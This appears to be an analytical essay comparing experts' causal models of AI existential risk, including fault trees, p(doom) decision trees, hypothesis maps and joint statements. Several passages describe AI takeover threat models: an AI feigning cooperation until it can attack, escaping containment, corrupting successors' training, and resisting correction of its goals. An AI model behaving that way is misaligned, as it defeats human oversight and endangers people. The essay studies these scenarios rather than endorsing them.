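The chance of catastrophe can depend heavily on recovery, as an invented example shows. Suppose both men expect a 1% chance each year that an AI escapes control. If every escape is fatal, the chance of catastrophe over a century is about 63%. If other AI systems stop 99% of escapes, it is about 1%. The two men could then agree on every event and on how often escapes happen, but disagree about whether one escape is enough to cause a catastrophe or whether the defenses also have to fail.

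LeCun's and Yampolskiy's claims about guardrails also differ mainly in the standard they apply. Most people consider a passenger jet safe enough to fly in, though nobody can guarantee that it will never crash. LeCun could admit that no guardrail is perfect, and Yampolskiy says that verification can come close to certainty. They seem to disagree about how strong a causal link is and how much safety is enough when a failure can't be undone.

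Only the claim that better AI is more controllable might contradict Yampolskiy about the direction of a causal link. In the models, the dispute is over whether greater capability makes AI easier or harder to control. Wallace and the anonymous engineer raised the same question when they reviewed Carlsmith's premises. But Yampolskiy's premise is only that guarantees become impossible, so he might accept that better engineering makes today's systems easier to control.

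Eight of LeCun's 15 premises don't appear in any divergence. They include his claim that the desire to dominate is hardwired into social species and that people have no significant incentive to build it into AI. The argument extracted from Yampolskiy has no premise about this, so he may agree, disagree or consider it irrelevant. Koçak and colleagues count conflicts but not agreements, so their results can't show how much of a causal model two speakers share.

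### Denying the model itself

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen concludes that arguments for existential risk from uncontrollable superintelligence are unfounded speculation. But the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how a misaligned AI could find security flaws, reach the internet, and improve itself where nobody is watching.

The models found two root disagreements. One is factual, about whether the arguments contain anything testable. The other, which they classify as causal, is about whether the scenario contradicts itself. Andreessen says that people who make the argument imagine an AI capable enough to destroy the world but limited enough for a coding error to throw it off course.

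Andreessen rejects Yudkowsky's argument as a whole, much as Blake distrusted the concerned group's "logic train" in the adversarial collaboration. None of his ten extracted premises is causal, and he doesn't say that an AI with the abilities Yudkowsky describes would fail to escape, or even that it would probably fail. This pair therefore counts toward the causal total, but we can't tell whether Andreessen would remove an arrow or weaken it.

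Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. The pairing of Yudkowsky's claim with Andreessen's also shows that a divergence is a weak sign of shared nodes. Yudkowsky's claim is about an AI escaping from its developers and Andreessen's is about the quality of an argument, but the models matched them as if they addressed the same proposition.

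### Arguments that remove a link

We can check whether this is typical using the catalog that Koçak and colleagues compiled of both sides' causal arguments about existential risk. The models grouped the optimists' arguments into 38 mechanisms with 101 supporting chains of premises, counting a chain once for each mechanism it supports. We can sort the mechanisms by how they relate to the familiar story in which capable AI develops dangerous goals, escapes control and causes a catastrophe.

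| Kind of argument | Chains | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| A link is absent or has the opposite sign | 22 | AI lacks the drives that evolution gave people (6); real intelligence rules out single-minded goals (4) |
| AI brings benefits, or the outcome isn't so bad | 21 | AI protects people from other threats (6); AI carries life beyond Earth (4) |
| A step is unlikely or far off, or other threats matter more | 20 | There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence (10); other catastrophes are more pressing (5) |
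| The argument for the risk is unsound or harmful | 14 | Fear of doom leads to bad rules and crowds out real concerns (4); the scenarios rely on oversimplified models (3) |
| Something prevents the harm | 12 | Human oversight and safeguards (4); rival AIs keep one another in check (3) |
| The danger lies elsewhere | 12 | People misuse AI (8); AI worsens existing social harms (4) |

The sorting is rough and relies on short summaries that the models wrote, but the optimists clearly do more than assign lower probabilities to the pessimists' steps. About a fifth of the chains deny or reverse a link, compared with four of the 56 objections from Carlsmith's reviewers. About a fifth are mainly about likelihood, timing or priority, while nearly half of the reviewers' objections were only about numbers. These differences could exist because the reviewers answered a form built around a chain, or because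 podcast guests are a different and more varied group. Either way, the forms may have made experts' causal models look more alike than they are.

The most common argument against a link is that AI won't want to dominate because it didn't evolve. This contradicts the claim that AI would inherit a drive to dominate, but not instrumental convergence, the best-supported mechanism on the pessimists' side. In that mechanism, AI with goals unlike ours seeks self-preservation and resources because they help it reach those goals, which requires no evolved instinct. An optimist who rules out inherited drives hasn't said whether useful subgoals could have the same effect. Some of these speakers may reject instrumental convergence, and others, like many of Field's respondents, may not know about it.

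The argument that real intelligence rules out single-minded goals is a clearer case. Four speakers thought that a system intelligent enough to destroy the world would also be able to weigh several goals or reason about ethics, so greater intelligence would make catastrophic goals less likely. Pessimists who think greater intelligence makes such goals more dangerous could perhaps accept part of this argument, since an AI might understand human values and still not act on them. But if the optimists mean that it *would* act on them, the two sides can't share a causal diagram and differ only in the probabilities they assign.

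The optimists who mention safeguards are easier to reconcile with the pessimists. Both sides could accept that human oversight makes catastrophe less likely and that a large gap in intelligence makes oversight less effective, but disagree about which matters more. The ten chains in which there is no near-term path to superintelligence are also easier to reconcile with the pessimists' views, because they concern when the event in the first node will happen.

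Both sides also fear human misuse. Eight optimists say the danger comes from people using AI, not from AI acting on its own. Among the pessimists, seven warn that governments or companies could use AI to control whole populations, and three warn that it could help malicious people cause a catastrophe. A diagram with a separate route through misuse could include all these views, although the eight optimists would leave out the route through autonomous AI.

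The benefits that some optimists expect are compatible with a route to catastrophe. AI could help prevent pandemics and nuclear war and still escape control. A pessimist could add those benefits to the diagram without changing any link between AI and catastrophe.

The podcast's guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and they had no reason to give a complete list of causes. Koçak and colleagues point out that the reasoning people state may differ from their private reasoning. An extracted chain contains what a guest chose to say in one conversation, plus some steps that a language model filled in.

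### Which catastrophe the worried researchers expected

The pessimists on the podcast don't all describe the same causal path either. The catalog lists 32 mechanisms on their side, supported by 115 chains. The most common mechanism, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, accounts for only 14 of those chains.

An earlier survey found a similar spread among specialists in AI safety and governance. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) report answers from 75 of the 135 researchers they contacted in August 2020. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The answers therefore don't show how likely the researchers thought a catastrophe was.

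| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world |
| Influence-seeking | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and people lose control once these are capable enough |
| Easily measured goals | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future |
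| War | A war that wouldn't have happened without advances in AI, or that AI made far worse, destroys humanity's prospects |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe |

The median probability for each of these was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. Few researchers individually considered all the scenarios about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more.

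The first three scenarios involve AI systems that take influence or control away from people. The median respondent gave them 50% in total, so even among specialists, the chain through conflicting goals typically covered only about half of the risk. Someone who put most of the probability on war would need a causal model with different nodes.

These differences don't have to be structural. A researcher who gives the superintelligence scenario a 5% probability hasn't ruled it out, and could accept a causal diagram with all five routes.

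The researchers weren't very sure of their answers: their median certainty was 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain). 69% said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. The scenarios also overlapped, so two people who expected the same events might have classified them differently. Clarke and colleagues advise treating the results only as "signposts" to the scenarios that people find plausible.

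The 20% for "other scenarios" is the highest median. Some researchers described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in a public write-up. A diagram drawn in 2021 from published arguments would have left out the unpublished ones, even if every researcher had accepted each arrow in it.

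## Diagrams built to hold opposing estimates

Since 2016, researchers have drawn several diagrams meant to hold the estimates of experts who disagree about AI risk. If those experts can all put their own numbers into one diagram, perhaps they differ only in the numbers. But in most of the diagrams, someone other than the experts chose the nodes, and in two, someone else chose the numbers as well.

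### Bostrom and Goertzel on one fault tree

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI far more capable than people might take over the world and pursue goals that are disastrous for humanity. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disputed core parts of this argument in two articles. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) placed both men's views on one diagram.

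They adapted it from Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), which borrows fault trees from risk analysis. A fault tree has a failure at the top and the events that would produce it below. AND and OR gates show whether the failure needs all of these events or only one. This tree has six basic events and only AND gates, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of six probabilities.

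| Event | Bostrom | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A self-improving AI of this kind is possible | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Somebody creates one and it improves itself | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Containment fails, and the AI becomes able to dominate the world | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4. People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5. It fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 6. No other agent deters it from acting unsafely | 1 | 1 |
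| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Baum and colleagues set events 1, 2 and 6 to 1 for convenience, because the dispute they were studying concerned the other three.

On event 3, Bostrom thinks an AI with bad goals might cooperate while people can still shut it down, then attack once it is strong enough. Goertzel doubts that an AI less intelligent than people could keep up the pretense, since "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". He expects it to reveal its bad values before it learns to hide them. Baum and colleagues let this dispute change the probability by only ten percentage points, because containment also depends on other things, such as how fast the AI improves.

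On event 4, Bostrom argues that it would be easier to build an AI with the goal of counting grains of sand than one with human values. Goertzel draws on a reply by the researcher Kaj Sotala, who argues that human values may be harder to learn than most concepts, but that AI systems are getting better at learning complicated things.

Event 5 is about whether an AI with bad goals would change them. Bostrom thinks it would have a reason not to, because its future self would be less likely to achieve its present goals if it no longer had them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, centered on things like joy, growth and choice.

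Bostrom's three probabilities multiply to 0.513 and Goertzel's to 0.1, a gap of about a factor of five. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for Carlsmith's reviewers, event 4 accounts for half of the gap, event 5 for 39%, and event 3, where the two disagree about deception, for only 11%. That disagreement matters little in this calculation only because Baum and colleagues chose estimates for it that are ten percentage points apart.

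They then combined the two men's estimates for each event, giving more weight to whoever they thought had the better argument. They gave Goertzel 90% of the weight on deception and 70% on the difficulty of safe goals, and Bostrom 90% on whether an AI would keep its goals. The combined probabilities are 0.51, 0.55 and 0.905, which multiply to about 25%. Equal weights give 26%. Averaging the two men's totals instead would give 31%, so the order of averaging and multiplying again matters.

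Baum and colleagues inferred all of these numbers from Bostrom's and Goertzel's published arguments, with low confidence, and warned that many could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Goertzel commented on a draft, which doesn't mean he approved it, and Bostrom isn't among the people they thank for comments.

This undermines one of Baum and colleagues' conclusions, that both men would seem to regard superintelligence as a major risk because even 10% is high. Goertzel's 10% assumes that three events will happen, because Baum and colleagues set the probability of each to 1. Yet they think the creation of a self-improving AI, one of the three, is far from guaranteed. If Goertzel gave that event a 5% chance, his total would be 0.5%.

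### Opposite policies from the same tree

The tree is more useful for explaining a disagreement about what to do. Bostrom favors strong confinement, which means cutting the AI off from the outside world, and has proposed a single international project whose scientists would also live in isolation. Goertzel thinks an AI is less likely to go wrong if it has plenty of contact with people. Baum and colleagues point out that confinement should make event 3 less likely but may make event 4 more likely, because an isolated AI has fewer chances to learn human values.

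Both men could accept that confinement has these two effects and still recommend opposite policies, because their estimates in the table differ. With Bostrom's figures, the chance of failing to give the AI safe goals is 0.9 and can rise only to 1, so confinement lowers the total risk as long as it makes a containment failure more than 10% less likely. With Goertzel's figures, the chance of failing to give the AI safe goals starts at 0.4. If it rose to 1, confinement would have to make a containment failure 60% less likely just to break even.

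### A route the tree leaves out

Because every gate is an AND gate, the tree excludes any catastrophe in which AI doesn't become able to dominate the world, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon. It also excludes a danger that follows from Goertzel's idea of universal values. He wrote that such values, if they exist, may be abstract enough to allow value systems that people would find abhorrent. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that starts with good values could therefore drift toward bad ones, but in their tree a catastrophe requires people to have failed to give the AI safe goals at the start.

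Suppose that every superintelligent AI converges on the same values, whatever goals it started with, and that there is a 50% chance these values are unsafe. With Goertzel's 0.5 for containment, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. On the tree it is 10%, because the tree includes the possibility that convergence makes an AI with bad goals safe, but not the possibility that it makes an AI with good goals unsafe. Including the second possibility would reduce the gap between the two men's estimates from a factor of five to a factor of two, without either man changing his mind.

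### Four numbers for nine opinions

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a decision tree that includes this kind of drift. It has four uncertain steps:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions, so that people can no longer interfere.
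- p₃ is the probability that its goals are misaligned, meaning incompatible with the long-run flourishing of humanity.
- p₄ is the probability that an AI with good goals at the start isn't corrigible, meaning that it won't correct those goals when they turn out to be flawed.

There are two routes to catastrophe, which they define as human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Either the AI has bad goals when it takes over, or it has good goals that go wrong later and that nobody can correct:

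p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner then chose values that roughly reproduce the published estimates of well-known people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the company heads Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. They took the estimates from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development.

| Person or group | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Result | Published estimate |
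|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 95% | >95% |
| Dan Hendrycks | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% | >80% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 10–20% |
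| Superforecasters | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

In Hinton's row, for example, the chance that transformative AI arrives and takes over is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. The AI has bad goals from the start in 40% of those cases, or 25.2% overall. In the remaining 37.8%, the AI begins with good goals but has a 60% chance of being impossible to correct, which adds 22.7%, for a total of about 48%.

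Growiec and Prettner say the values are only illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the people named. Readers could easily miss this warning because the table puts LeCun's name beside a 1% chance of takeover. Growiec and Prettner also know of no study that has asked experts for these four probabilities.

The good match between the last two columns isn't evidence that these people accept the tree, because the formula can reproduce any estimate from 0% to 100%. If p₁ and p₂ are 100% and p₄ is zero, for example, it gives whatever value we choose for p₃. When all four numbers can vary, infinitely many combinations usually give the same estimate. The table uses 35 chosen numbers to match nine estimates.

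LeCun's estimate fits several very different opinions. All the figures below except those in the first row are invented.

| Opinion | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Total risk | Risk once transformative AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner's values | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Transformative AI almost certainly won't arrive | 0.02% | 90% | 40% | 25% | 0.01% | 50% |
| It will probably arrive, but people will keep control | 90% | 0.02% | 40% | 25% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
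| It will take over and treat people well | 100% | 100% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

LeCun argued on a podcast that people could use good AIs against rogue ones, which sounds most like the third opinion. His estimate of the total risk is compatible with all four, so we can't tell from it which one he holds.

There is some evidence about the superforecasters' p₁, the probability of transformative AI, which has a fitted value of 20%. The skeptical group in the adversarial collaboration gave "powerful AI" a median probability of 90% by 2100, and most of that group were superforecasters from the tournament that produced the 0.38%. The 20% may still be right, because transformative AI, unlike "powerful AI," must outperform people at physical work. If p₁ is really 90%, lowering the chance of takeover from 10% to 2.2% gives 0.38% again.

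Growiec and Prettner point out that several different views lead to about 20%, and they don't claim that the fit supports their tree. They also note that these views have different consequences for economic growth. In their model, a true growth explosion requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back.

Their tree excludes some opinions. It includes no existential risk without a takeover, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. It also treats every takeover by a misaligned AI as a catastrophe, though Aschenbrenner gave that step only 50% in his review of Carlsmith's report. But fitting the four numbers to a person's total can't show whether that person holds one of these excluded opinions. For example, someone whose entire 20% came from AI-assisted terrorism would fit the table as well as Bengio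 does.

To test the tree, researchers would have to ask people for the four probabilities and, separately, for the risk of catastrophe if AI never takes over. Anyone whose last answer was well above zero would be rejecting the tree, even if their four probabilities multiplied to their overall estimate.

### Maps of disputed hypotheses

A diagram can also represent a disagreement without any numbers. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah (2019) turned disputed hypotheses into boxes, each containing a question that a reader can answer yes, no or "defer". Arrows lead from the answers to other hypotheses, dangerous scenarios and research approaches.

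One box contains the question of whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. If it will, a catastrophic failure would more likely be very hard to recognize in advance. Whether it would be that hard to recognize is the question in another box, and a yes there favors research that aims for something close to proof that an AI is safe. If the first AGI isn't such an agent, developers have a better chance of correcting mistakes as they go. Some people think the idea of an agent is too unclear for either answer, and would defer until someone clarifies it.

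This map is useful for showing why two safety researchers work on different things. Eight people gave Cottier and Shah feedback on drafts, including Garfinkel, who was one of Carlsmith's reviewers, and Eric Drexler, who had argued that advanced AI might be many separate services instead of one agent. People on both sides of that question therefore had some chance to object.

The map is less suited to people outside AI safety. Cottier and Shah left out several premises because they seemed uncontroversial within that community. One is orthogonality, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence can have any goal. Goertzel's idea that superintelligent minds converge on the same values is hard to reconcile with orthogonality, and so is the view of some podcast guests that real intelligence rules out single-minded goals. The map has no box for this premise, so these people can't record their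 disagreement with it.

One reader commented that the map also omits misuse and the possibility that AI makes nuclear war more likely. The same reader thought it should include the question of whether AI developers will be careful by default, and one of the map's authors agreed that this "seems like a real crux". Participants in the adversarial collaboration later argued about much the same question.

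Another reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to AI outcompeting people economically. The author who replied couldn't be certain of the original reason after a few months, but suggested that pursuing goals would make AI a stronger competitor. The author also said that another possible arrow was left out because the connection wasn't strong enough to fit within the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow on this map may therefore reflect limited space rather than the absence of a connection.

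### From a map to a calculation

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) expanded the map and tried to make it quantitative. It drew on a literature review and discussions with experts, and divided the subject into modules, including ones on the paths to high-level machine intelligence, how fast AI might improve, whether training could accidentally produce systems with goals of their own, and how much safety research could help.

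One path through these modules starts with high-level AI that acts like an agent and may try to modify itself or design a successor. If that is feasible, progress could become very fast, and one system or coalition might get far enough ahead to dominate the world. If the system is also misaligned and nobody can correct it, the path ends in catastrophe. Each of these steps is a node because experts dispute it.

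*Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence*, one of the project's posts, describes the failure modes as the model's "principal outputs". Besides takeover, they include a gradual loss of control in which no AI has to seize power. Unlike Baum and colleagues' tree, the model can therefore represent the view of someone who fears a slow decline in human influence.

An arrow in this model means that knowing about one node changes the estimate for another. The project's members warn that the first node doesn't always cause the second. This is sensible for a calculation, because an estimate can depend on a sign of danger as well as on a cause. But before anyone could use the model as the expert diagram in the mental-models approach, someone would have to decide which arrows are causal.

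The members made more progress on the map than on the probabilities. They planned to collect experts' probabilities and beliefs about the structure, and to let users replace either with their own. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, they were still asking readers what would be useful and how to proceed. By 2022 they had an initial version of the software capable of accepting probability estimates. If users can replace arrows as well as numbers, two experts can both use the software without sharing a causal model.

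An early demonstration of the software did include a complete chain, the one from Carlsmith's report. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a later account, the demonstration treated Carlsmith's argument as the "inside view" and weighed its result against separate prior estimates from an "outside view". A skeptic like Blake, who distrusted the whole "logic train", could then give the inside view little weight without doubting particular premises.

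### Trees that experts grew themselves

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) started from interviews with experts instead of their published arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, usually for about an hour each. In a conditional tree, each node is a possible event, and each connection has a number showing how much one event raises or lowers the probability of the next. All of these trees ended in the same outcome, a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a direct cause.

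Interviewees first gave their probability of that outcome. The interviewer then asked them to think of events by some early date, such as 2030, that would noticeably change their estimate. They chose one they considered at least 10% likely, described it in more detail, and said what the risk of extinction would be if it happened. They then usually did the same for two later dates, assuming the earlier events had happened, so most trees showed a series of increasingly strong warning signs.

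Three of the published questions, whose codes suggest they came from the same interview, illustrate such a path. By 2030, AI systems do serious administrative harm in some country, for example by freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for more than a year. By 2050, AI causes large numbers of deaths and the response is ineffectual. By 2070, there is still no AGI that meets a set of tests for alignment.

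McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions and had eight superforecasters rate them. Of the questions they compared, those about deaths and administrative harm ranked first and second, but even the first would resolve only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. Both questions cover steps in what looks like one interviewee's path, and they ranked highest even though the superforecasters were less worried than most of the interviewees.

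It is harder to say whether different experts produced similar trees. Sorted by topic, 44 questions were about faster AI progress, 29 about society, politics or the economy, 25 about alignment and 25 about harm from AI, with some questions counted more than once. So the experts didn't all describe the same kind of event. But these totals don't show how often two experts independently named the same event or put similar events in the same order.

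The institute found its experts through its funders and its own contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. If their trees turned out to be alike, that would mostly show that worried experts share a model.

McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm and that the experts put more weight on whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. The institute drew separate summary trees for small samples of experts and forecasters.

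People with different trees may still share a causal model, because they chose events based on how much they would learn from them. Suppose two people agree about what causes what, including that highly capable AI is a necessary step toward catastrophe. One is sure that such AI is coming, so she would learn nothing from its arrival and leaves it out of her tree. The other thinks it has a 30% chance and puts it first.

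Conversely, experts with similar trees can have different causal models. The interviewers didn't require the links to be causal or ask whether they were. They also offered $1,000 for questions that turned out to be among the most valuable, which rewards a good warning sign as much as a good explanation. Two experts could both choose the freezing of people's assets, one seeing it as a cause of catastrophe and the other only as a symptom of lost control.

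Question writers turned each interviewee's rough ideas for nodes into something a forecaster could check, and adjusted thresholds so that the answers wouldn't be too predictable. The interviewer, rather than the interviewee, approved the final version.

*All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* suggests taking the structure of another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. Researchers could have each expert do this with a tree that someone else made. They would also have to ask which links the expert would remove and what the tree is missing.

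## Joint statements by experts who disagree

Most of the diagrams built to represent opposing estimates attribute models to experts who never endorsed them. A signed statement is better evidence of what an expert accepts, because the expert could have refused its wording. That evidence is stronger when signers had more control over the text. Their control varied widely across three documents that experts with different views of AI risk produced together in 2025 and 2026.

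### Eleven points of agreement

In April 2025, two groups published very different accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI that automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, whose effects spread gradually. Seven months later, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed eleven claims that both groups accept.

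The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with the others. According to the authorship note in Asterisk, the magazine that published the article, they rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The idea came from a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

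The article is about what happens before and after "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Such AI could do almost everything people can, but faster and more cheaply.

| Shared claim (shortened) | Main kind | What the groups still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI | Cause | Whether that could end somewhat before strong AGI |
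| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Cause | Whether it can come out of a laboratory |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Forecast | How much the scores reveal about real work |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not exist | Forecast | When strong AGI will come |
| 5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Forecast | Whether something far bigger will quickly follow |
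| 6. AI alignment is unsolved | Present state | Whether other controls will be enough |
| 7. AI must not control critical systems | Policy | Whether people could safely hand over control later |
| 8. Transparency and audits are beneficial | Policy | – |
| 9. Governments must be able to track the AI industry | Policy | – |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Policy | – |
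| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad | Cause | Whether automating AI research would cause an explosion at all |

The policy claims are weak evidence of a shared causal model. Two people can want independent audits for different reasons, one out of fear of an AI takeover and the other to find out whether products work. Kapoor and colleagues present many of these policies as sensible in any possible future, so people can support them without changing their causal models.

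The more precise forecasts stop around 2029, before most of the events the groups disagree about. Even for that period, the *AI 2027* group only barely agrees that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median for its arrival is 2030, Larsen's is 2033 and Lifland's is 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect it anytime soon, and they think people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

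### Where the shared causes stop

The first claim includes a causal mechanism that both groups accept for AI short of strong AGI. When AI automates one part of AI research, something else limits the pace, so research speeds up but not dramatically.

The second claim is that strong AGI would bring a break with normal economic change, but much of this follows from the definition. A system that does virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply, could hardly leave the economy unchanged. Kapoor and Narayanan think of strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. They think building it would require feedback from the real world, which limits how fast it can happen. If it arrived within ten years anyway, they would conclude that their view had failed. They accept that strong AGI would bring such a break, but they think it is unlikely to arrive, at least in the next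 decade.

Two of the shared claims mention catastrophe. The sixth is that people should not give AI systems enough power to pose a catastrophic risk if the systems are misaligned. The eleventh is that rapid progress in secret could be catastrophic because secrecy prevents oversight and coordination. Both groups therefore treat a powerful misaligned system as dangerous, although a system with "enough power to pose a catastrophic risk" is dangerous by definition.

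They disagree about whether people could keep such power from strong AGI. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect other control mechanisms to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment essential. Kapoor and Narayanan think mechanisms other than alignment will help manage the effects of AI. The shared causal claims don't extend to catastrophe because they don't include the step from strong AGI to people losing control of it.

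This gap may be partly structural. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, argues against six theses that it attributes to Kapoor and Narayanan, including that control without alignment is enough and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". If superintelligence is impossible, its node in a causal model has a probability of zero, but if the word is meaningless, there is no node to assign a probability to.

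### A shared mechanism for an intelligence explosion

The eleventh claim leaves open whether automating AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that preliminary evidence suggests it could. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers, according to a Spanish-language news article, Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio*.

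They describe a feedback loop in AI software, and concentrate on software because developers can put a better program to work almost immediately, while new chips and data centers take years. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, the effect is the same as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

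Chan and colleagues also agree on what could slow the loop down, though they are unsure how strong these frictions are.

| Friction | How it slows progress | What Chan and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Each further advance takes more research | Probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but the data are limited |
| Computing power | Researchers need it for experiments | Could prevent an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs |
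| Data | The supply of internet text is growing too slowly | Depends on the field; AI research gives fast feedback, while biology may not |
| Tasks that are hard to automate | The remaining human work holds up the rest | Needn't prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough |
| Slow processes | Training a model can take three months or more | No direct evidence |

They summarize the balance between a growing workforce and diminishing returns in a number, r. After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and fades if r is below 1. A simple version shows why. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and E the total research effort so far, and suppose that S = Eʳ. The AI workforce grows in step with S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of S is then proportional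 to:

S^(1 − 1/r)

Two experts who accept this whole model can still disagree about whether to expect an explosion or a slowdown, because of a modest difference in their estimates of r. Suppose one thinks r is 0.8 and the other thinks it is 1.2. After software efficiency has doubled ten times, the first expects its growth rate to have fallen to about 18% of its starting value, while the second expects it to have more than tripled.

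Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. These estimates are uncertain, and the simple formula assumes that each improvement starts speeding up research immediately. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't head toward infinity at a fixed date unless the time needed to go around the loop rapidly shrinks toward zero, though growth can still be faster than exponential without this.

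Kapoor and Narayanan didn't sign this paper, but some of the frictions it describes resemble their objections. They think that external bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, would stop self-improving AI from reaching superintelligence. Suppose AI makes most research work 100 times as fast but can't speed up some steps at all. If those steps take up 10% of the time now, research as a whole becomes about nine times as fast. If they take up half the time, it becomes only about twice as fast. Two experts could share this model and disagree only about how much of the time those steps take up. Their disagreement would be structural if one thought better AI could remove the bottlenecks and the other thought it never could. Kapoor and Narayanan take roughly the second view about improvements in technical design.

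### From an explosion to catastrophe

Chan and colleagues follow the causal path further than the joint article does. As people do less of the research, they lose opportunities to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Misaligned systems could then corrupt the training of their successors or get past containment measures, and might form persistent networks that act against human interests. Chan and colleagues warn that losing control in this way could end in catastrophe, and that in the worst case AI would push people aside or wipe them out.

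The paper also describes dangers that don't require misaligned AI. New threats could arrive faster than society can adapt to them. For example, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. A country or company could also turn a small lead into overwhelming power, and that prospect might tempt its rivals to attack first. These causal paths lead from an intelligence explosion to catastrophe without passing through conflicting goals, so they don't fit the six-premise chain.

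The authors don't assign a probability of catastrophe to any of these paths. They also say an explosion might do less harm if AI becomes superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, or if it speeds up safety research too. Hinton and Bengio can both sign this even though the list of published estimates that Growiec and Prettner used puts Hinton at 50% and Bengio at about 20%.

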